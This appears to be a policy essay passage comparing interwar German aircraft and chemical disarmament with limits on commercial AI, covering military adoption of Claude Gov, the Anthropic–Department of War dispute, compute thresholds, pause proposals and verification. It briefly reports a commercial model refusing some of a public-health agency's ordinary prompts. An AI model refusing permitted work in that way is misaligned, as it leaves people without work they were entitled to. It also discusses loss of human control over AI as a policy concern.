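The appendix codes military and civilian chemicals as hard to distinguish throughout 1850–2020. Many dangerous chemicals look like harmless ones, the same equipment can make both, and many civilian plants can switch quickly from one to the other. The war gas from Hoechst's indigo plant and Gerhard Schrader's discovery of tabun during pesticide research both fit this description.

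Some parts of the German programme were easier to recognise, such as the bomb-resistant mustard gas factory at Ammendorf and the army's special stations for filling shells. Vaynman and Volpe accept that dedicated military plants can be recognised, but point out that a country can make gas without them. In an emergency, Germany might have used its ordinary chemical works, as it did in 1915.

Their coding of integration fits less well. They treat chemicals as having many civilian uses but few military ones, because only small specialised units used poison gas. That is true of gas, but IG Farben also supplied the German forces with petrol, rubber and the ingredients of explosives, often from the same sites. An inspector looking for mustard gas at Ludwigshafen could have learned much about Germany's supply of explosives. The dead zone therefore better describes the German chemical industry as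 a whole.

The appendix suggests that Allied inspectors could work in Germany in the 1920s because the country had lost the war and had little choice but to accept the loss of secrecy. Their orders were to separate general-purpose machines from those specially meant for war material, which was often impossible. Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster's example of Rheinmetall, which made artillery while claiming to develop railway equipment. Inspectors had to return repeatedly and without warning. France, Britain and the United States would not have accepted such inspections in 1932.

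### German industry after 1945

After the Second World War, the Allies banned Germany from producing any aircraft, civil or military, under the Potsdam Agreement of August 1945. Germans could not run an airline either, so foreign companies served German cities. These restrictions lasted until 1955, when West Germany regained most of its sovereignty and a new Lufthansa began flying.

A complete ban is much easier to check than a partial one, because any aircraft factory violates it. But the Allies could enforce a complete ban after 1945 only because their troops occupied the whole country and they had taken over its government. In the 1920s they held only the Rhineland and depended on German officials to let them into factories. They had also promised Germany a civil aircraft industry after six months.

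The length of the ban also mattered. Junkers had survived the short ban of the 1920s by making other goods, but few firms could keep their aircraft staff together that way for ten years. The victors also recruited many German engineers for their own programmes. When West Germany formed an air force in the 1950s, it began with foreign aircraft. Some design work still continued abroad, as it had in the 1920s. Willy Messerschmitt, for example, designed aircraft in Spain.

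The Allies could not ban the chemical industry in the same way, because Germans needed fertiliser and medicines. They seized IG Farben and in the early 1950s divided its western works among several companies, the largest being BASF, Bayer and Hoechst. This reversed the merger of 1925 but left most of the factories and chemists in place. Separate firms had shared out gas production among themselves in 1916, so the break-up alone would not have prevented them from doing so again. West Germany's 1954 promise not to make chemical weapons, and its dependence on the countries to which it made that promise, probably did more to prevent it.

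### How the Chemical Weapons Convention inspects a working industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, does much of what the League's experts had thought unworkable. It bans its members from making or possessing chemical weapons, and its inspectors visit factories that continue to make and sell chemicals. According to Vaynman and Volpe, only North Korea, Egypt, Israel and South Sudan are outside it.

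The convention sorts chemicals by risk so that inspectors don't have to watch the whole industry. The first list has the strictest rules and covers substances with almost no peaceful use, such as mustard gas and sarin. The second covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and the third covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Of the three mustard gas ingredients that worried the experts in 1932, thiodiglycol is now on the second list and sulphur chlorides are on the third. The other ingredient, ethylene, is on none of the lists because industry uses far too much of it for inspectors to follow.

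Lists go out of date, as the experts warned, so the convention also has a general rule. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity suited to that purpose. This covers new poisons as well as chlorine, which is on none of the convention's lists, although Vaynman and Volpe place it on the third. The rule requires a government to have a peaceful explanation for what it holds, though intent can still be hard to prove.

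Trade secrets were still a problem when negotiations on a chemical weapons ban began in 1980. Western governments insisted on mandatory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. The negotiators then agreed on "managed access", which lets a site's operators cover sensitive equipment or lock up data while inspectors check for weapons. Chemical firms helped to design the procedures. Many of them already reported to safety and environmental regulators at home, so they had less to fear from another set of inspectors than firms had in 1932. The biotechnology industry, by contrast, strongly opposed inspections, and the treaty banning biological weapons still doesn't provide for them.

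The 1920s lacked nearly all of this. No treaty banned every country from possessing gas, and few governments knew their own chemical firms in detail. Chemists also took much longer to identify small traces of a substance. Above all, the major powers had not agreed that they could do without gas. By the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to give it up, partly because they had other weapons they valued more.

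A similar convention would probably have caused Germany some trouble in the 1930s. Inspectors at Ammendorf would have had a good chance of finding mustard gas after 1938, and Germany would have had difficulty explaining the tabun factory at Dyhernfurth as a pesticide works. But the inspectors would have had no reason to object to the petrol plant at Leuna, the rubber plants or the ammonia works, which mattered far more to Germany's war effort.

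## How closely does commercial AI resemble these industries?

Commercial AI resembles the interwar German chemical industry more than the aircraft industry, because armed forces can use the civilian product with few changes. The German army bought the same ammonia as farmers, and the US military now uses versions of the AI models that companies sell to businesses. The aircraft industry is a better guide to what happens once armed forces have the product, because they still need data, trained people and practice.

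Vaynman and Volpe apply one theory to aircraft, chemicals and AI, but do not compare AI companies with Luft Hansa or IG Farben. The comparison below is therefore an inference from separate evidence on each industry. The evidence on military AI comes from the United States between 2024 and 2026, and other countries may differ.

| | German aircraft | German chemicals | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
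| In civilian hands | Designers, small factories, airline crews | Large plants and thousands of products | Models, chips, data centres, engineers |
| What the military had to add | Combat aircraft, big factories, trained crews | Some new plants, and weapons to fill | Secure networks, military data, testing, trained users |
| Time to first military use | Months, for improvised units | Almost none for shared products | Months, or longer for a firm without clearance |
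| Time to an effective force | At least five years | Two to four years for new plants | Unknown |
| What an outsider could see | Combat aircraft, but not plans for airliners | Plants, but not the purpose of their products | Data centres, but not the work inside them |

### What civilians already hold

An AI model that writes text or code is a large file of numbers. A company trains it by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. In the United States, private firms own the leading models, employ most of the engineers who can make them, and own or rent the data centres. A government that wants military AI today therefore starts with an industry already working at full scale, as the German army did with chlorine but not with aircraft.

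The civilian and military versions of a model also share most of their development. The best public account is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work.

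Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, has three kinds of protection. Its training makes it more likely to follow human intentions, software monitors for harmful use and sometimes intervenes, and customers accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software cannot block anything. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The military usage policy also allowed offensive cyber operations and other work that the commercial policy did not.

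These differences are much smaller than those between an airliner and a bomber. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. To turn a Ju 52 into a bomber, German engineers had to add bomb racks, sights and guns, all of which an observer could recognise.

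### How quickly the US military adopted commercial models

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That year the defence department used it "in connection with various military operations", according to an appeals court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Office use grew much faster after December 2025, when the department opened GenAI.mil, an internal platform with a military version of Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said the department had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August, the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026).

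These totals overstate the military effect, much as counting training aircraft overstated the strength of the Luftwaffe in 1934, because a clerk who has drafted one letter counts the same as an intelligence analyst who uses the system all day. In June the Department of War said that staff had created hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and had cut many tasks "from months to days". But the department was promoting its own platform, and doing paperwork faster does not necessarily make the military stronger.

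Adding a new supplier took longer than signing up users. In February 2026 the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced that the platform would offer OpenAI's ChatGPT. ChatGPT became available there more than six months later, together with Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, staff could now get "a first, second and third opinion".

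The Department of War wants to move faster. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary of the department's January strategy by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. That may be realistic for a supplier already on the platform, but a new firm may also need a security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months of vetting.

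### What the armed forces have to add

A commercial model contains little information about a particular army's fuel stocks, radar records or plans. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) therefore gave the armed services 30 days to list their data at every level of secrecy and how to access it. Secret data also needs secure networks. The department planned to run Grok on both classified and unclassified networks, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research centre at the US National Defense University.

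Testing adds more time. The department and the cloud companies that hosted Claude tested a new model's security and its answers to realistic prompts before the department approved it for operations. Defence contractors then had to build Claude into their own products. Users also need practice, because an officer who trusts every answer may be worse off than one without the tool.

Some military tasks may be beyond current commercial models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department in early 2026 that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. He was arguing for a policy he believed in, but a company has little commercial reason to understate what its product can do. If he was right, a general-purpose model in such a weapon would resemble the Ju 52 as a bomber, which was available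 immediately but performed poorly.

The American record therefore shows the time to first use but not the time to full conversion. The gap between first use and full conversion may be shorter than it was for the Luftwaffe, because software spreads faster than aircraft. However, user numbers cannot show when a force has started to fight better.

### What an outsider can see

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a big building, a lot of electricity and cooling. But a foreign observer cannot tell from outside whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to choose bombing targets. The Allied officers who toured the dye works in 1919 had a similar problem, because the closed vessels they saw could have held any of a hundred compounds.

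The company that made the model may not know how it is used either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not read the department's prompts or directly see how the department used Claude. An inspector with full access to Anthropic's offices would have learned little about military operations, and German ammonia works raised the same difficulty for inspectors.

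Outsiders know about the American programme largely because the department advertises it. A government that wanted to hide such a programme could buy the same service through a civilian agency without announcing it.

### Could rival states monitor AI?

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe forecast that attempts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". They place AI in the dead zone of their theory because any sign of a system's military purpose would be hidden in its code, and inspectors who saw the code might learn about many other weapons and products. The superpowers failed to limit anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s for the same two reasons.

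They suggest that states could agree on how to behave with AI instead of on what they may possess. They acknowledge that other states could then respond to a violation only after it had done its damage.

The American evidence fits both parts of the forecast. Claude Gov differs from the commercial model in ways no outsider could observe, and more than half of the department's workforce has used commercial AI.

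A few months earlier, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) had reached a more hopeful conclusion about a narrower problem, the training of models on thousands of specialised chips. Each advanced chip would carry a mechanism that helped inspectors check whether its owner had followed an agreed rule, without revealing the owner's data. States would declare where their data centres were, and inspectors would visit to confirm that the chips were present and that nobody had tampered with them.

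Baker argues that, with enough preparation, each obstacle would be no worse than one that states overcame in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no more than that of nuclear inspections. States could also start with a weak system and strengthen it. The strongest nuclear systems have had no known major failure, but earlier ones missed secret sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

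Vaynman and Volpe's account of the nuclear case points to a weakness in this argument. They think states accepted nuclear inspectors because nuclear technology is isolated from most other military and economic activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology. A data centre might serve a bank, a hospital and an air force on the same day. The nuclear precedent therefore applies only if checks on chips can show whether the owner obeyed the rule without revealing anything else. Baker wrote that such methods still needed research.

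Both forecasts could be right. Baker's inspectors would check how firms train models, while Vaynman and Volpe are mainly concerned with military uses. Two rivals might be able to verify the size of each other's training runs and still not know which models help to aim missiles.

The history of chemical weapons is also a reason to be cautious about calling a problem "insurmountable". The Chemical Weapons Convention now does much of what the League's experts thought unworkable in 1932, though this took 65 years and the main powers had to change their minds.

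### What happens when a firm refuses?

The German state took over Junkers within months of Hitler's appointment, while IG Farben asked for its petrol contract. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War is a modern test of how much a firm's consent matters.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept or be declared a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that using the act would have meant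 treating the company as essential to national security instead of as a threat.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

The department could still get AI elsewhere after the refusal. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. Junkers, by contrast, made the only aircraft that could fill most of the first German bomber squadrons, so the air ministry had more reason to seize the company than to exclude it.

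Even so, officials did not act as if Claude were easy to replace. Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because the military was not its main customer. Its contract with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. Luft Hansa, by contrast, depended on state subsidies and courted the Nazis when it feared losing them. But a government can also put pressure on a company through its other customers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that the designation might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts.

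Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The court accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the law Hegseth had used, which covers sabotage by an adversary.

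On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The court was reviewing a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges held that a supplier could be a risk under that law even if its motives were good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targeted deception and subversion, and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly.

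The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the government's position, arguing that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, but it does not justify barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

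The rulings also address how much control a maker keeps after delivery. The California court found that Anthropic could not change a delivered model or switch it off. The company restricted military use only through contracts, which it had no technical means of enforcing. The appeals court's majority answered that the department would need newer versions, which Anthropic would shape through training.

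A government that seized a model could therefore use it immediately but would still need engineers to build the next one. German aircraft design teams were likewise still valuable after their first bombers became obsolete. No one knows whether AI engineers would keep working for a company after a seizure. Neither ruling settled whether the US government could force a firm to supply a model, because Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic instead.

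### Where the comparison breaks down

Allied inspectors could enter any German factory because Germany had lost a war. Limits on AI would probably have to bind rivals such as the United States and China, and neither could send inspectors to the other without permission. The 1932 disarmament conference is therefore a closer parallel than the Treaty of Versailles, and it produced no treaty. But governments that had voluntarily negotiated their own limits would find evasion harder to excuse than Germany did.

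A company can also copy a finished AI model to another data centre as fast as it can send a large file, whereas German factories needed years to multiply their output of aircraft. But the number of copies that can run at once depends on the supply of chips, so chips and data centres are the nearest equivalent to aircraft factories. Disarmament is harder too, because a government that deletes a model cannot easily prove that nobody kept a copy, while inspectors in Germany could destroy a rifle and know that it was gone.

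Some proposed limits on AI aim to prevent accidents or a loss of human control, which could happen without a hostile state. Baker gives the example of a rule that developers must stop training a large model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level. Such a rule would apply equally to an office assistant and a military system, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Conversion time would also matter much less, because a civilian model could cause the harm without being turned into a weapon. German officers wanted to escape the Versailles limits, whereas a government might want to obey a safety rule for its own protection. It could still be tempted to cheat if it feared a rival would gain an advantage.

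## What does the German case suggest for limits on AI?

Most current proposals for limits on AI would restrict how companies develop the most capable models, whoever the customer is. Germany's record is weak evidence about whether such limits are worth having, because supporters of the limits fear accidents and loss of control as well as military use. It is better evidence about how limits fail after governments adopt them.

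### Thresholds that go out of date

By 1924 aircraft had improved so much that Germany asked the Allies to revise the Nine Rules of 1922. The nearest equivalent to these rules in AI law is the compute threshold, a limit or trigger based on how many operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

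On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributes the statement to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also said that the 10²⁶ threshold, used alone, had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

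The Nine Rules limited performance, so they became too strict as ordinary airliners got faster. A compute threshold can instead become too lax, because it limits an input that developers learn to use more efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts many AI tests on one scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years), so Anthropic's proposed cut would offset about 15 months of progress. The Allies took the same time to revise the Nine Rules after Germany asked, from March 1924 to June 1925.

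A compute threshold can also become too strict, because each year more companies can afford large training runs. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Their forecast may be too high if outsiders generally overestimate training compute, as McCandlish says they do for Claude. The research institute Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the workload manageable, but lowering it, as Anthropic proposes, would keep dangerous capabilities covered, and no single threshold can do both for long.

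One alternative is to limit a measure of the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out drawbacks, including that this loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and then make the model much more capable during that stage. Junkers similarly presented an airliner for approval with weak engines, then fitted stronger ones abroad.

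Compute thresholds still have the practical advantage that a developer can calculate a training run's compute before starting it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended them only as a first filter that would trigger tests and risk assessments, and advised regulators to update them and add other measures. The German experience supports that limited use. It also suggests that the law should set a date for revising the thresholds, so that the regulator does not wait for a company to complain or for an incident to expose the gap.

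### A ban on civilian development itself

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader limit in September 2026. Their bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and require developers to pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

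The bill is closer to the ban on building any aircraft in Germany, which lasted until May 1922, than to the Nine Rules. An inspector would not need to know what a system was for. The bill also covers latent capability, since its definition of superintelligence includes any system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Allies similarly scrapped Adolf Rohrbach's four-engined airliner because of what it might become.

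The airliner also shows that such a rule would sacrifice useful civilian products. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is serious because current models outperform most people at many tasks, and the summary does not explain how to measure "human cognitive performance". A regulator would have to decide this case by case, as Allied inspectors did with the undefined term "war material".

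The bill's supporters include people who build these systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who expects "an existential catastrophe for humanity" if development continues on its present path. Someone who believes that would accept losing some useful products. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a halt, and the bill would stop his company from doing much of its work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he expects great benefits, thinks companies can build AI safely and fears that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first.

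The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it did, the American government could enforce it at home far more easily than the Allies could enforce Versailles, because it would use its own courts and police against its own companies. The bill's main weakness would be abroad.

### Work that moves to other countries

Germany was most successful at moving small, specialised operations abroad, such as the school and test centre at Lipetsk, but the large Junkers plant near Moscow was a disappointment.

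AI work could move more easily in one way, because an engineer can use a data centre in another country without leaving home. A company would need chips and electricity there but few of its own staff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A rule covering only these companies would therefore probably leave out much of the total, though the estimate does not show how much of the remainder is abroad.

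The strongest tool against relocation is control over chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. In the 1920s, by contrast, many countries could build aircraft. Sanders and Casar would make export controls and international agreements part of American policy. Amodei also wants to keep export controls while the United States seeks cooperation with China on safety. But sales controls can fail if nobody checks where the goods go. In 1923 the Reichswehr bought Dutch fighters, some with British engines, by telling the seller that they were for Argentina. Enforcing a chip rule would likewise require tracking chips after delivery, including those sold to companies that rent them out.

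Export controls do nothing about a rival that already has enough chips. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a federal AI agency and accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban that only the United States would observe. His distinction is sensible, because if others refuse to join, a country can end a temporary pause but would remain bound by a permanent ban while they went ahead.

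### Knowledge that survives confiscation

German aircraft designers and chemists kept their skills through the years of disarmament, and AI researchers would also keep their knowledge if a government deleted their models. The agency in the Sanders and Casar bill would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but the people who had trained it could try again, probably for less money. CNAS, an American security think tank, projected some years ago that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. If that trend holds, a rival could spend about $1 million to match a destroyed model that had cost $1 billion to train five years earlier.

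Two proposals for international agreements on AI treat research knowledge in opposite ways. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. The other proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms, on the theory that governments would be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to use them.

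Anthropic's disclosure weakens the theory behind Plan A. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) argues that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous, if they are not already. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 2,900 chips for the same time. A government would struggle to hide 29,000 chips and their power supply, but it could spread 2,900 among ordinary data centres. Monitoring therefore still works against the largest projects, but each gain in efficiency makes it less reliable against smaller ones.

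A ban on research would slow those gains, but it would be hard to write and enforce. Gerhard Schrader discovered the nerve agent tabun while looking for a pesticide, so a rule based on the purpose of research would have allowed his work. AI researchers also cannot always tell in advance whether a method will make models safer or only more capable. A ban broad enough to cover surprises like Schrader's would also stop much harmless research.

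Governments could instead pay researchers to do other work. Contracts for wind turbines, trams and vacuum cleaners kept the staff of the Göttingen wind tunnel together, which preserved Germany's ability to rearm. Keeping expert teams together would help during a temporary AI pause, because the same people could improve safety and later resume development. It would be a risk under a permanent ban, since the teams would be ready to restart whenever a government allowed it.

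### How much time does a pause buy?

A short pause does little to set back a field that can regrow quickly. Germany's aircraft workforce grew fourfold in 1933, so starting with an industry half the size might have delayed rearmament by only about a year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a similar calculation for Anthropic. In November 2026 the company announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

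The estimates below come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The waiting periods would have to apply the whole time AI is taking over more of its own research.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
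| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

By this estimate, a six-week stop in one activity would delay overall progress by about 6 per cent of six weeks, or two and a half days. Research continues during the stop, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods. A two-week waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model, and the delays add up.

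These are medians from a forecasting model with very uncertain inputs, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. But even if the true effect were ten times as large, it would be less than five weeks. The broad result is believable because it depends mainly on research continuing during the delay, which Anthropic has confirmed.

Critics therefore consider the company's measures far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. No American lead over China is that long, so he wants an early pause followed by negotiations for an international deal. If the negotiations failed, he would have the United States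 resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei says little about international coordination and appears to think careful choices at home could achieve most of what is needed. The two disagree largely because they expect safety research to take different lengths of time.

However, a pause could be worthwhile even if it hardly delayed new capabilities. For example, Anthropic might need six weeks to close a security hole before training a more dangerous model. The company would have to show what it had fixed.

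### Can outsiders verify a slowdown?

Some researchers think limits on AI can work without stopping commercial AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job it runs on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how many hours. The company would then publish how it divides its compute between research on new capabilities and other uses, such as serving customers. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 per cent of compute to 20 per cent, while serving customers takes 51 per cent. This would leave the industry more room to grow than a ban would.

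German history gives a reason to worry about such accounts. The Reichswehr hid secret spending from parliament behind invented budget items, and a company could similarly label research as customer service. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a firm allowed to spend 20 per cent on capabilities research could still exceed that allowance by about 30 per cent. That would be a large breach, but much smaller than if the firm ignored the limit completely.

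AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic has also started working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

A review of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows the extent and limits of such access. The evaluator METR saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster.

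The League's chemical experts feared in 1932 that inspectors would have to see trade secrets, and METR's review shows that this is still a problem. An evaluator can see the evidence but may be unable to show it to anyone else. An American regulator that trusts METR may accept its word, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American evaluator. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a possible model, since its inspectors belong to an international body and follow procedures that protect trade secrets. Governments would need similar procedures for data centres in place before a crisis.

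### Agreeing on the response in advance

By the late 1920s the Allies were already failing to act on violations of the Versailles limits that they knew about, so better verification would not have saved those limits. Current AI declarations do more to collect warnings than to establish how to respond to them.

The most prominent example is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's text lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration is still open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries. The United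 States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

The promises are useful but limited. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers will disclose known risks and keep the means to shut down their models, including during training. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels. Allied inspectors in Germany relied heavily on informers, so these channels could matter as much as formal inspections. The signatories also commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and they see value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones.

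But the declaration sets no common risk limit that would oblige a company to stop, and no penalty for breaking a promise. The signatories do not agree to create a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents, and recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments still have no agreed response to an alert from a company. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc.

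The American equivalent is also voluntary. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China to report incidents. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but the Allies of the 1920s shared plenty of information and still disagreed about what it meant.

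A binding treaty would face the same difficulty. If auditors found that a country had used 7 per cent more compute than it declared, some members would suspect cheating and others would blame an accounting error. In 1920 the British and French prime ministers disagreed in this way about German delays. A treaty could reduce such arguments by fixing in advance how large a discrepancy counts as a violation, who decides and how soon members must respond. Requiring unanimity would give every member a veto, and the control commission in Germany slowed considerably after the Allies began requiring it in 1923.

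Strong automatic penalties also have dangers. France's demand for an international force that could act quickly was one reason its 1932 disarmament plan attracted little support. The occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 hurt Germany badly but also ended most inspections for almost two years. Governments might refuse to join an AI treaty that exposed them to severe penalties over a disputed measurement, and a country facing such penalties might expel the inspectors.

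The Allies did better when they withheld something Germany wanted, such as when they delayed their withdrawal from the Cologne area in 1925. Similarly, the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could agree to suspend deliveries to a member of an AI agreement that broke the rules, and resume them once it complied. That would work only against countries that still needed imported chips, and only if the suppliers accepted the lost sales.
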